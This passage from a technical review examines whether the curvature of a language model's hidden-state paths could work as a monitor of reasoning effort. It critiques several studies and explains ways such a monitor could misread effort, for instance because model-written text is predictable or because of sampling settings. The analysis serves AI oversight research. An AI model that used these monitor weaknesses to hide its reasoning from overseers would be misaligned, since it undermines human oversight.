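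Skean and colleagues also found that the layers of Pythia-410M with lower curvature did better on 32 tasks such as classifying and grouping texts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a network's layers change gradually with depth, so any two properties that peak or dip in the middle will correlate strongly.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to make practical use of this correlation in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*. They wanted to choose the best layer for a classifier that detects hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. One rule they tested chose the layer with the lowest curvature. Neither this rule nor the others they took from earlier work performed consistently well across models and datasets. A new rule, based on how many independent directions the hidden states occupy, did better. They used curvature only to choose a layer, so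 their result does not rule out using it to score a text.

| Study | Tested on | Text | Shares authors with the 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Fedorenko | GPT-2 family, Pythia-1.4B, OPT-1.3B, RWKV, BERT-large | Sentences of 6 to 19 words | (original) |
| King and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B | Narrative passages; sentences of 10 to 30 tokens | Yes, both |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Gemma-2-27B | 600 narrative passages | Yes, Hosseini |
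| Skean and colleagues | Pythia up to 1B, Mamba, BERT-base | Wikipedia text of 30 or more tokens | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Two people | One ten-minute story | No |

All of these studies that tested a trained GPT-style model on ordinary prose found straightening, although the Gemma model does not reliably show it when learning a task from examples. However, the independent evidence from GPT-style models stops at 1 billion parameters. None of the studies tested a reasoning model, and their texts were far shorter than a chain of thought of several thousand tokens.

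### Surprising sentences and the model's own sentences

The remaining two experiments from 2023 concern predictability, and they matter most for a monitor. Skean and colleagues did not repeat either of them.

In one, Hosseini and Fedorenko compared the curvature of each of the 8,408 sentences with its average surprisal. They took the surprisal from counts of three-word sequences in a large collection of web text:

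$$-\log_2 P(w_n \mid w_{n-2}, w_{n-1}).$$

In the untrained model, surprisal and curvature had almost no correlation beyond the input. In the trained model, more surprising sentences had more curved paths, and the correlation was strongest around layer 20. A grammar-based measure of surprisal gave a similar result. Both surprisal measures correlated with curvature more strongly than word frequency did, so rare words alone do not explain the effect.

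The relationship is weak. The scale of the main plot ends at 0.20, and a correlation of that size would account for 4 percent of the variation between sentences. Counts of three-word sequences are also a crude proxy for GPT-2 XL's own predictions, and King and colleagues later used the model's next-token entropy instead.

In the other experiment, the researchers gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of each of 5,815 sentences and had it write the next seven by greedy decoding, which means choosing the most probable token every time. They compared the results with the first ten tokens of the human originals. For one sentence that began "He is a", the human had continued with "young pup and will learn over", and the model wrote "very good player, he is a".

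The two sets had similar curvature in the early layers. From about layer 7, the model's sentences straightened more, and the gap was widest around layer 20. The researchers repeated the test with 7-token continuations and, for longer sentences, 14-token continuations, using 1,573 sentences each time. The result held both when the model searched for the most probable whole sequence and when it picked at random from the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

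Hosseini and Fedorenko conclude that the model is biased towards straight paths when it generates text. But the hidden states of GPT-2 XL depend only on the tokens so far, whoever chose them. If a person had written "He is a very good player, he is a", the model would have traced the same path when processing it. The difference in curvature between the two sets therefore comes entirely from the words. Greedy decoding selects the most probable word under the model at each step, and more predictable sentences tend to have straighter paths anyway. Hosseini and Fedorenko did not compare the model's sentences with equally predictable human ones, so the experiment cannot show whether the model has any further bias towards straight paths.

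Nearly all the text that a monitor of reasoning effort processes is written by the model itself. The model's representations of that text will have low curvature partly because the text is predictable to the model, regardless of how much reasoning went into it. If the operators set the alarm threshold using human prose, the monitor could rate all of the model's output as low-effort.

The same problem arises within a single answer. A model may write a stock phrase such as "let me check this again" during its hardest step, and the path through that phrase may well be straight. If a user asks for a string of random digits, almost every token will be surprising, although the task requires hardly any reasoning. A sampling setting that makes the model choose less probable tokens more often would probably raise the curvature of its output, and an operator could mistake this for a change in effort.

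One way to reduce the problem is to compare only passages that were equally predictable to the model. Another is to run the same transcripts through a second model of similar ability. If much of the straightness arises because the text is predictable to the model that wrote it, each model's text should follow a straighter path in that model than in the other one.

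## Curvature and uncertainty about the next word

The 2023 experiments linked curvature to predictability by comparing whole sentences, but a monitor needs a score at every token. King and colleagues tested for the link at each token, by checking whether a model's next-token uncertainty is higher when the path up to that point has been bending more sharply.

### A weak correlation in the middle layers

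Their measure, contextual curvature, is the average of the three most recent turning angles at one layer. They compared it with next-token entropy at the same position, in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. Averaging more than three angles did not predict entropy any better.

The researchers used two kinds of text. One was LAMBADA, a collection of story passages whose last word people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. The other was a set of 5,815 single sentences. At each layer, they fitted a straight line

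$$\hat{H}_k = a + b\,C_k$$

to nine tenths of the data, where $C_k$ is the contextual curvature and $\hat{H}_k$ the predicted entropy. They used the line to predict entropy in the remaining tenth and recorded the correlation between the predicted and actual values. After each tenth had served once as the test set, they averaged the ten correlations. This procedure, called cross-validation, guards against overfitting. A line with two fitted numbers can hardly overfit, though, so the result is close to the plain correlation between curvature and entropy.

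The correlation was positive in the middle layers and peaked at about 0.15, near the layers where paths are straightest on average. King and colleagues also measured the average length of the hidden-state vectors and the average size of the steps between them over a similar window. Both were linked to entropy more weakly, or only in later layers.

Word frequency could also explain the correlation, since what follows a common token may be easier or harder to guess than what follows a rare one. The researchers measured how much curvature adds to a prediction from each token's overall probability, which they estimated by having the model write 1,000 short sequences. This is the right design, but frequency is a weak baseline. They did not test whether curvature adds anything to a prediction from the entropy at the previous token, the surprisal of the last few tokens, or whether a sentence has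 just ended.

The correlation between curvature and entropy develops during training. Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many points in its training on 300 billion tokens, and King and colleagues examined six of them. In the earliest copies, curvature was high at every layer and barely predicted entropy. After about 0.7 percent of training, curvature fell substantially in the early and middle layers and its correlation with entropy rose sharply. This timing is only weak evidence that one change depends on the other, because almost everything in a model changes during training. An untrained model also spreads its probabilities almost evenly at every position, which leaves little variation in entropy to predict.

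### Five ways to nudge a hidden state

To test for a causal link, the researchers added a vector to one token's hidden state at a middle layer (21 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, 11 of 32 in Pythia-2.8B). The vector was a fifth as long as the step to the next token's hidden state. They kept everything else at that layer fixed, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the changes in contextual curvature and entropy. They did this 300 times per token, calculated the correlation between the two changes for each token, and averaged the correlations over tokens.

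The five kinds of nudge differed only in the directions allowed.

| Kind of nudge | Allowed directions | Reliable link between the two changes |
|---|---|---|
| Full-space | Any | No |
| Random-subspace | A plane chosen at random | No |
| Activation-subspace | The two directions in which hidden states at that layer vary most | No |
| Trajectory-subspace | The two directions that best capture the text's own steps so far | Yes |
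| Planar | The plane of the last two steps | Yes, the strongest |

King and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions are robust to changes in curvature outside the trajectory. Simple geometry explains much of this pattern without assuming such robustness. Only the part of a small nudge that lies in the plane of the last two steps changes the last turning angle much. A nudge of a fifth of a step within that plane can change the angle by about 11 degrees. A nudge of the same size in a random direction spreads over all 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL, so its typical size along any one direction is $0.2/\sqrt{1600} = 0.005$ of a step, which changes the angle by about 0.3 degrees. The parts of the nudge in the other 1,598 dimensions can change the entropy without affecting the curvature much.

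If entropy were equally sensitive to every direction, the correlation for full-space nudges would be about $\sqrt{1600/2} \approx 28$ times smaller than for planar ones, even if the effect inside the plane were the same. The researchers reweighted the nudges so that the sizes of the curvature changes matched across the five kinds, but this does not remove the entropy changes caused by the dimensions outside the plane.

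The positive result is more informative. On average over many tokens, planar nudges that sharpened the turn raised entropy, so the hidden state's position in that plane does affect the model's uncertainty. But later layers may not be responding to the bend itself. If the step keeps its length, sharpening the turn also moves the current state closer to the state of the token two places back, and that similarity alone might make the model less certain. King and colleagues moved only the current token's state. A better test would keep that state fixed and move the earlier ones so that the path bends more.

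The direction of the effect also depends on the layer. In the late layers of Pythia-2.8B, planar nudges that increased curvature lowered entropy. These nudges also scrambled the model's ranking of possible next tokens, which nudges in the middle layers had largely preserved. The researchers therefore attribute the reversal to general disruption. That explanation is plausible, but it limits the causal claim to the middle layers.

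### Training models to have straighter or more curved paths

In the third experiment, King and colleagues trained 12-layer versions of GPT-2 on 100 million tokens of books and Wikipedia. They trained some models with a penalty for curvature in layers 7 and 8, some with a reward for curvature, and some with neither. They trained three models of each type, with different random starting weights.

The models with straighter paths had lower entropy on all three test datasets, and those with more curved paths had higher entropy on two of the three. The researchers describe these effects as small. They also scored only the sentences whose curvature had risen in the more curved models and fallen in the straighter ones, so the average effect over all sentences could be even smaller.

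This experiment shows that the penalty can lower entropy, but the straighter paths may not be the cause, because the penalty affects all the model's weights during training. In a well-calibrated model, average entropy equals average prediction loss, so lowering only the entropy, as the penalty did, can make a model overconfident. King and colleagues leave open how the penalty affects calibration.

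### What a correlation of 0.15 is worth to a monitor

The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that one quantity explains in the other. Here that is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, or about 2 percent.

To express the same strength as an AUROC, suppose a monitor has to separate two equally large groups, and group membership correlates with curvature at $r = 0.15$. Let $d$ be the distance between the groups' average scores, in units of the standard deviation within each group. For equal groups, $r = d/\sqrt{d^2 + 4}$, and therefore

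$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}} = \frac{0.30}{0.989} = 0.303.$$

If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the difference between a random positive case and a random negative one has an average of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The chance that this difference is above zero is

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.2146) \approx 0.58,$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A threshold that flags 5 percent of the negative cases would catch only 9 percent of the positive ones.

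A monitor could average its score over hundreds of tokens, which would help if the noise in individual tokens cancelled out. However, even averages over whole sentences correlated with surprisal at no more than about 0.20 in the 2023 results.

Anyone who can read a model's hidden states can also read its next-token probabilities and calculate their entropy exactly, so a curvature score that predicts 2 percent of the variation in entropy is no use as a substitute. Curvature can help a monitor only if the other 98 percent of its own variation is informative. That variation might reflect effort, but it might also reflect grammar, punctuation or noise.

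Entropy can be fairly informative by itself. In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, answer each of 500 competition problems 20 times. Entropy averaged 0.26 bits per token in correct responses and 0.54 bits in incorrect ones, and it ranked incorrect responses above correct ones with an AUROC of 0.746. Hard problems probably contribute to this, because they produce both more errors and more uncertainty. But 463 problems received both correct and incorrect answers, and in 88 percent of them the incorrect answers had higher average entropy. Correctness is a different target from effort, so 0.746 and 0.58 are not directly comparable, but a path statistic still has to improve on figures like 0.746.

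*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes the kind of comparison needed to evaluate curvature, but uses probes on hidden states instead. It tests whether the probes can predict a correct answer better than length, the model's confidence in its tokens and the difficulty of the question do. Early in the reasoning, hidden states add little to predictions across questions once difficulty is included, but they still help separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

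The missing comparison with entropy matters even where a path statistic seems to work in practice. *Geometry of Divergence* uses such a statistic to decide when an AI agent should think before acting. The method tracks the hidden state at the end of each user message and turns on the model's thinking mode when the cosine between the two most recent changes in that state falls below a threshold. The thresholds ranged from −0.10 to −0.20, so a turn of slightly more than a right angle was enough. On τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the success rate rose from 24.1 percent without thinking to 39.6 percent with this method.

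That second figure uses the better of two path statistics in each of four settings. Both versions also made the model think on the first two messages, and that alone brought success to about 35 percent. The curvature trigger by itself averaged about 39 percent, with thresholds that differed between settings. So the trigger may add about 4 percentage points. The paper does not test whether an entropy trigger would do as well.

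### Uncertainty is not effort

Even a perfect measure of uncertainty would not measure reasoning effort. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model that assigns similar probabilities to "company" and "company's". The entropy is high, but the two continuations mean nearly the same thing and the choice doesn't affect the reasoning. King and colleagues similarly note of their own measure that entropy can be the same whether the likely next words are "happy" and "glad" or "happy" and "expired".

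Conversely, a model can be almost certain of its next word after a lot of reasoning. Suppose a model is asked whether 2,021 is prime. It tries dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on, until the fourteenth prime, 43, gives 2,021 = 43 × 47. When it then writes that the number is not prime, it is almost certain of each word. A monitor based on entropy around the answer would therefore rate the problem as effortless.

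Most text in real chains of thought resembles this second case. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) finds that models generate most tokens with low entropy. The uncertain tokens are often connectors such as "wait", "however" and "because". According to *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total entropy.

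*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates phrases that steer the reasoning, such as "let's try a different approach", from all other text, including calculations. The other text had consistently lower entropy. Models became confident in their calculations early in training, while the variety of their strategies kept growing. A curvature score that closely tracked entropy would therefore tend to be low while a model was calculating, even though calculation is often most of the work in solving a problem.

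High entropy at a connector might mean that the model is choosing between two lines of argument, or only that several words would fit. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews this literature and finds no consensus on which explanation is correct.

### Human reading times and sentence boundaries

The best case that paths contain information beyond how predictable each word is comes from research on human readers. People read surprising words more slowly. Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, tested whether they also slow down at words that move a language model's hidden state off its recent path.

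The measure, trajectory extrapolation error, comes from fitting a straight line to the hidden states of the last three words and extending it by one word. With a least-squares fit, the predicted state is

$$\hat{h}_t = \frac{4h_{t-1} + h_{t-2} - 2h_{t-3}}{3},$$

and the error is the distance between $\hat{h}_t$ and the actual state $h_t$. Unlike an angle, this distance also grows with the size of the steps.

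Barenholtz calculated the error at layer 6 of the smallest GPT-2 model for ten stories totaling about 10,000 words, which 181 people had read one word at a time. The error had almost no correlation with surprisal (0.044), and it predicted reading times even after allowing for surprisal, word frequency, word length and the time spent on the previous word. It still predicted them after also allowing for the size of the latest step ($\chi^2(1) = 6.32$, $p = 0.012$).

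The effect is tiny. People took about 0.8 percent longer to read words with low surprisal but high extrapolation error than words that were low on both (an increase of 0.008 in the logarithm of reading time). Words with high surprisal and low error took about 4 percent longer (an increase of 0.039). If a typical word takes 300 milliseconds, these delays are about 2 and 12 milliseconds. With 845,479 recorded reading times, an effect this small can reach statistical significance.

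The effect also appeared in garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to expect the wrong structure ("The horse raced past the barn fell"). Extrapolation error helped predict reading times for these sentences ($\chi^2(1) = 12.7$, $p = 0.0004$), while surprisal did not. However, the test used only 24 sentences, and extrapolation error contributed less when the analysis allowed each sentence to have its own average difficulty. Two Pythia models gave the same main result for the stories.

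The idea that words interrupt a steady course has less support. Barenholtz reports that the direction fitted to the previous three words has an average absolute cosine of 0.44 with the next step, far above the 0.029 expected from random vectors. But the fitted direction, that of $h_{t-1} - h_{t-3}$, shares the point $h_{t-1}$ with the next step, $h_t - h_{t-1}$, so even unrelated hidden states would give a cosine of about −0.5, or 0.5 in absolute value. For the step after that, which shares no point with the fitted direction, the measured value drops to 0.10. Extrapolation error can still predict reading times, but these figures do not show that the hidden states were following a steady course.

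The study also leaves out next-token entropy, so a monitor might already be able to get the extra information from the model's output. This information seems to concern grammar, since low surprisal combined with high extrapolation error was especially common at words such as "and", "as" and "that", which are easy to predict but begin a new phrase.

He and colleagues provide a second piece of evidence that grammar plays a role. Knowing whether a word ended its sentence greatly improved predictions of curvature in Qwen3-4B, but only slightly improved predictions of surprisal. This suggests that the path reflects sentence structure that surprisal mostly doesn't capture. They did not test this directly, because they did not use surprisal as a predictor of curvature. A monitor also hardly needs hidden states to find the end of a sentence.

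Shifting the angle by one word is enough to reverse the relationship between curvature and the surprisal of the next word. He and colleagues measure the angle at a word using the step to the following word, which is not yet available to a monitor. Measured this way, the path was straightest at the last word of a sentence, just before surprisal peaked at the next word, which seems to contradict King and colleagues. But the latest angle a monitor can use at the end of a sentence is the one at the second-last word, where curvature was rising.

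Part of the pattern may come from how He and colleagues handled punctuation. They averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a word and counted a full stop as part of the word before it. Averaging two unrelated states halves the variance of the result. If the hidden states of neighbouring words were pure noise, with a variance of 1 for ordinary words and one half for the last word, the expected cosine at the last word would be

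$$-\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1.5 \times 1.5}} = -\frac{1}{3},$$

which gives 109 degrees instead of the usual 120. At the words on either side it would be $-1/\sqrt{2 \times 1.5} \approx -0.58$, or 125 degrees. The path would therefore seem to bend more just before the end of the sentence, straighten at the last word and bend again afterwards, much as He and colleagues observed, without any change in how the model processes the text. Real states of a word and its full stop are not unrelated, so the true effect of averaging is probably smaller. Repeating the analysis with each full stop as a separate point on the path would show how much of the straightening remains.

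## Learning a task from examples in the prompt

Ordinary prose rarely requires a model to work anything out, so the results on sentences don't show how curvature behaves when a model has to solve a task. Hosseini and colleagues, who found much more straightening in natural text than in shuffled text, also gave Gemma-2-27B tasks that it could learn only from its prompt. In this process, called in-context learning, the model's weights stay fixed but its predictions change with what it has read.

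### Random walks on a grid of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced the simplest of these tasks in *ICLR*. In the version that Hosseini and colleagues used, 36 common words sit at random positions on a 6 by 6 grid. A random walk moves from each word to one directly above, below or beside it, and the model receives only the resulting list of words. To predict the next word, it has to infer from the list which words are neighbours, because their positions are unrelated to their meanings.

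The researchers tested the model on five-word walks, 200 for each condition. Each test walk came either early in the list, between tokens 5 and 64, or in the last 64 tokens of a list of up to 1,024. Neither the walk nor any four-word piece of it appeared elsewhere in the list. Early in the list, the model gave similar logits (the raw scores it converts into probabilities) to valid neighbours and other words, but late in the list it scored the neighbours clearly higher.

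The late walks also straightened more than the early ones in layers 15 to 25, by 0.75 standard deviations ($d = 0.75$). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random late walk would straighten more than a random early one about 70 percent of the time.

Average straightening rose with prediction quality. Across five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens, its correlation was 0.87 with the difference between neighbour and non-neighbour logits, and 0.99 with the neighbour logits alone. But each correlation is computed from only five averages, and any two quantities that rise steadily with context will correlate strongly. Even the numbers 1 to 5 have a correlation of 0.98 with their squares. Using straightening to monitor a model would require knowing whether the model predicts straighter walks better at a given length, which the averages can't show. The experiment also had no equally long list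 of words in random order, so some of the straightening might come from being late in a long text.

Three other measures also changed with longer context, but they add less support than they appear to. The normalised Menger measure gave a larger effect ($d = 1.39$), but it is not independent confirmation because it is another way of expressing the turning angle. Its effect may be larger because it dampens the scatter from sharp turns, such as the turn of nearly 180 degrees when a walk doubles back from "apple" to "bird" to "apple".

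The other two measures describe how the seven points of each path (the test walk and the two words before it) are spread out. With longer context, the points occupied fewer dimensions ($d = 1.37$) and lay more along a single direction ($d = 0.93$). Both measures ignore the order of the points, so shuffling the points would not change the result.

### Copying or inference

A model can do well on this task without representing the grid. When "apple" appears again, for example, it can just predict one of the words that followed "apple" earlier in the list. For this reason, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) asks models for the word two steps away.

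*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) tested the copying explanation on Llama-3.1-8B with a 4 by 4 grid. Induction circuits are groups of attention heads that do this kind of copying. Some heads bring information about the previous word into the current hidden state, and others use it to find what followed the same word earlier in the prompt. The model normally put about 90 percent of its probability on valid neighbours. This fell to about 30 percent when the 32 strongest heads of the first kind were disabled, and to about 40 percent when the 32 strongest of the second kind were disabled. Disabling 32 random heads left it at about 85 percent.

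The heads that bring in the previous word might also straighten the path. Suppose each hidden state is an equal mixture of the vectors for the current and previous words, and that different words have unrelated vectors. Neighbouring states then have a correlation of 0.5 and states two words apart have none, so the formula for stationary sequences gives a curvature of 90 degrees instead of 120. However, these heads are active from the start of the list, so they don't by themselves explain why straightening grows with context.

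Hosseini and colleagues tried to check for copying with a third condition, in which the test walk at the end of the list had already appeared once near the start. The repeated walks were no straighter than new ones ($p = 0.95$, $d = 0.007$), and the neighbour logits differed only slightly. The researchers took the similar logits as evidence that the model does not rely on copying alone.

This condition is a weak test because the new walks were new sequences of steps the model had already seen. The grid has 60 pairs of neighbours, or 120 possible steps, and a long random walk takes each step about equally often. In 1,000 tokens, the model sees each step about eight times, and repeating a test walk adds just one more. A model that copied single steps would therefore treat repeated and new walks almost identically. Either the model copied the repeated walks and inferred the new ones, and curvature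 did not distinguish copying from inference, or it used the same method for both and there was no difference to detect.

A harder version of the task hides the grid by making each of 16 positions stand for a category, such as animals or food. Each time the walk visits a position, the model sees one of four words from its category. Longer context again straightened the test walks ($d = 1.16$). The researchers also left some word pairs from neighbouring categories out of the context and used them in the test. The model still predicted these steps much better than it did early in the list, and the paths still straightened ($d = 0.6$).

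A model cannot produce this result by copying exact word pairs, but it might by copying more loosely. If "cat" and "horse" have followed "rain" in the prompt, a model that already represents these two words as similar to "dog" could predict "dog" after "rain" without inferring a grid.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that copying and inference work in parallel. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts showing walks on a grid or a ring, then replaced the final hidden state from one kind of prompt with that from the other. Doing this in late layers shifted the predictions towards the other structure, including steps that the receiving prompt had never shown. But the transplanted state may already contain a prediction that the model copied from the original prompt, so the result does not settle the question.

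A model may represent the grid without being able to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, compared two ways of presenting a walk to four open models. The models continued the walk well when it was part of their own reply, but much worse when it was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before their continuation. Their hidden states reflected the layout about equally well in both cases. Likewise, a straighter path could show that a model has absorbed some structure from the text, but not that it is using this structure to answer.

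### Questions, templates and answers

Few-shot prompts, which give several solved examples and then a new question, are more typical of practical use than random walks. Hosseini and colleagues took few-shot tasks from earlier work, including *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). They used 100 prompts per task, each with eight solved examples and a ninth question for the model to answer.

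The researchers divided each example into phases. In the task about countries and capitals, the question might be "Q: Latvia" and the answer "Riga", with a fixed template between them (a line break followed by "A:"). They measured straightening separately in each phase, using only prompts that the model answered correctly.

The template became steadily straighter with each example ($F = 152.7$, $p < 0.001$). The $F$ statistic compares the variation between successive examples with the variation within each, and chance alone gives a value of about 1. The answer's straightening did not detectably change ($F = 0.67$, $p = 0.72$).

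| Task | Example | Question | Template | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | Latvia → Riga | Less straight after the first example | Steadily straighter | No detectable change |
| Count the colours | snake, gold, indigo → two | Sharp change after the first example | Straighter | No consistent pattern |
| Give the position of the fruit | pear, coyote, capybara → first | Sharp change after the first example | Straighter | No consistent pattern |
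| Choose the last of five words | affable, believe, carefree, zoom, moray → moray | Less straight | Less straight, then recovers | Less straight, then recovers |
| Solve a riddle | Clues → one of five options | No reliable change | Options straighter | Less straight |

In the capitals task, straightening occurred with the predictable format, not at the step where the model produced the answer. A monitor based on straightening would have detected that "A:" was appearing for the ninth time, but not whether the capital was hard for the model to find.

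The large drop in the question phase after the first example ($d = 2.18$) is also a poor sign of effort. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the model stops treating questions as a linear continuation once it recognises the task. But the first question also comes at the start of the prompt, and language models often give the opening token a much larger vector than any other. A path that leaves such a distant point turns by about 90 degrees at the next token, whereas a path through unrelated states of ordinary size would turn by 120. If the measured path includes the opening token, the first question could look unusually straight for this reason.

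The phases also don't match the model's computation exactly. A language model predicts "Riga" from its hidden state at the colon, which Hosseini and colleagues count as part of the template. Li and colleagues copied the hidden state at the colon from prompts with examples into prompts without any, and this was often enough to make Gemma 3 models perform the task. Copying states from the other formatting tokens mostly failed.

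Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* by blocking information flow between parts of the prompt in Gemma-2 models. The final separator between question and answer gathered information from the examples, while the earlier separators added little that the model could not get elsewhere.

Some of the work of solving the task therefore happens in the phase that straightened. The repeated format is still the more likely cause of the straightening, since the list of options in the riddles also straightened, before the model had to answer. Keeping the template but pairing the questions with random answers could test this, because there would be no task to learn. If the template straightened just as much, the format would be enough to explain the straightening.

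### Riddles

The riddles came from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and each had five options. The researchers compared the path of the model's internal representations with no solved riddles in the prompt and with eight. With eight, the path was much straighter over the options ($d = 1.8$) but less straight during the answer phase ($d = 1.0$). It showed no reliable change over the question ($p = 0.21$).

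The format alone does not easily explain why curvature rose in the answer phase. An answer such as "Answer: (E)" is mostly fixed text, so repeating it eight times should have lowered the curvature. The increase could in principle reflect work on the riddle, but Hosseini and colleagues do not compare easy riddles with hard ones. They also report no accuracy for this task, so it is unclear whether the eight examples helped the model.

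Other geometric measures do track accuracy on few-shot tasks. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied seven models on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. They measured how well the hidden states at the end of the prompt lined up with the directions the model uses to output each label. Solved examples improved both this alignment and accuracy, and uninformative labels in the examples reduced both.

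So hidden states can contain information about solving a task that curvature does not reveal. However, Yang and colleagues computed their measures over whole sets of questions with known labels, and a monitor of open-ended reasoning would have neither the sets nor the labels.

### From short answers to long reasoning

The grid, few-shot and riddle results all come from one model family, Gemma 2, and mainly from the base version of its 27-billion-parameter model, which has had no training to follow instructions or reason at length. Hosseini and colleagues did not change the curvature directly to test whether this would change the model's performance. In the few-shot tasks, they analysed only correct answers, so they could not compare the paths of successful and failed attempts.

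The short answers also make the measurement crude. A one-token answer has no turning angle of its own, so any angle assigned to it must use neighbouring tokens, such as the colon before it. A longer answer would give more angles but also contain more predictable text.

None of the tasks let the model write a chain of thought. If the pattern for templates also holds in long reasoning, the representations of numbered steps and repeated equations would become straighter as the text goes on, and a monitor that measures curvature could wrongly indicate that the reasoning is getting easier.

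## Recall and reasoning compared across layers

One advantage of a layer trajectory over a token trajectory is that it has the same number of points however long the text is, with one for the input and one for each layer. Pandey and colleagues used layer trajectories to compare reasoning prompts with simpler ones and concluded that curvature reflects the complexity of the computation. If they are right, a monitor could estimate how hard a question is for a model before the model starts its answer.

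### Five kinds of prompt

The researchers wrote 150 prompts, 30 of each of five kinds. They ran the prompts through GPT-2 Small (12 layers), TinyLlama-1.1B (22 layers) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers) and measured mean curvature in radians.

| Kind of prompt | Example | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variations on a word | "a small cat" | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Single nouns | "eagle" | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
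| Ambiguous words in sentences | "I walked along the river bank" | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Analogies | "hot is to cold as fast is to" | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Multi-step reasoning | "All mammals breathe air. Dolphins are mammals. Therefore dolphins" | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The path turned by an average of 41 to 48 degrees at each layer for reasoning prompts and 15 to 18 degrees for variations on a word. The sharpest turns came roughly 20 to 45 percent of the way through the network. Pandey and colleagues note that earlier work places the retrieval of stored facts at a similar depth, so sharp turns there would be consistent with recall as well as reasoning.

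The top and bottom rows of the table support the researchers' conclusion, but the rows between them do not. "Eagle" requires no more reasoning than "a small cat", yet single nouns had a curvature 0.20 to 0.25 radians higher than variations on a word. The gap between single nouns and multi-step reasoning was only slightly larger, at 0.22 to 0.29 radians. "Cat" appears as an example of both single nouns and variations. Sentences with an ambiguous word, which pose no problem to solve, had a curvature within 0.04 radians of that of the analogies.

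The study also has no recall condition, such as a question about the capital of France. The phrase "A small cat" requires no answer. Some of the analogies depend on stored facts, since completing "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to" requires knowing which country Tokyo is in.

### What the controls rule out

Pandey and colleagues ran four controls, but only two of them test curvature. (The others check whether related words cluster together and whether the plots look similar under different projections.)

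In one control experiment, the researchers shuffled the order of the layers before computing the path. They report that this made curvature uninformative, so the result depends on the sequence of layers and not just on how spread out the hidden states are. In the other, they ran the prompts through untrained copies of the models. The differences between the kinds of prompt shrank to less than 0.05 radians and were no longer significant ($p = 0.41$), so the original differences must come from training.

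The difference may depend on training without reflecting reasoning. Training also teaches a model to respond differently to long and short texts, full sentences and fragments, and common and rare words. An untrained model has learned none of this, so the control would give the same result if curvature tracked only prompt length. Hidden states in the untrained models also barely changed direction from layer to layer (their cosine similarity stayed above 0.92), so curvature could differ little between prompts.

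### Length, wording and averaging

The researchers did not match the prompts for length or wording. They describe the prompts as 5 to 15 tokens long, but their examples range from "cat" to a comparison of A, B and C of about 18 tokens. The printed reasoning examples contain several sentences and are all longer than any of the variations on a word.

The researchers built the path by averaging over all the tokens in a prompt, although one part of the paper says that they used only the last token for single-word prompts. Prompt length therefore matters, because averaging over more tokens can change the curvature even if the model processes every token in the same way.

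To see this, suppose that the step each token takes at a layer has a part common to all the tokens in the prompt, with variance $S$, and an unrelated part specific to that token, with variance $T$. Averaging over $n$ tokens keeps the common part but divides the variance of the specific part by $n$. If the cosine between successive steps is $\rho_S$ for the common part and $\rho_T$ for the specific part, the averaged path turns by an angle $\theta$ with

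$$\cos\theta = \frac{\rho_S S + \rho_T T/n}{S + T/n}.$$

With $S = 1$, $T = 4$, $\rho_S = 0.6$ and $\rho_T = 0.95$, the path turns by 28 degrees per layer for one token and by 48 degrees for the average over 18 tokens. That gap is wider than the gap between single nouns and reasoning prompts. These values are invented, and other values would make longer prompts look straighter, but they show that length alone could produce an effect of this size.

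The opening token's unusually large vector may worsen the problem, because that token can be the only one on the path in a one-word prompt but is one of 18 in an 18-token prompt.

Some of the reported numbers also need checking. One ratio in a figure about ambiguous words comes from "mock data", according to the caption. The curvature for analogies is 0.54 to 0.61 in the main text but 0.58 to 0.65 in the appendix. The effect sizes for reasoning prompts compared with variations on a word, 2.19 to 2.48, are too small for the reported means and standard deviations. With those means and standard deviations, the two groups would barely overlap, and the effect size would be about 3.4 on the rank-based scale the researchers used. Their code is public and runs in a few hours on a consumer graphics card, so rerunning it would be easy.

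A fairer test would change as little of the prompt as possible. Both versions could begin with "A is greater than B. B is greater than C." One could then ask how A compares to B, which the prompt states, and the other how A compares to C, which the model has to infer. The prompts would differ by a single letter. If, across many such pairs, curvature were still higher when the model had to infer the answer, length and averaging could not explain the difference.

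Pandey and colleagues hypothesize that curvature could be used to flag difficult inputs, but they stress that all their findings are correlations.

### The same logic in different subject matter

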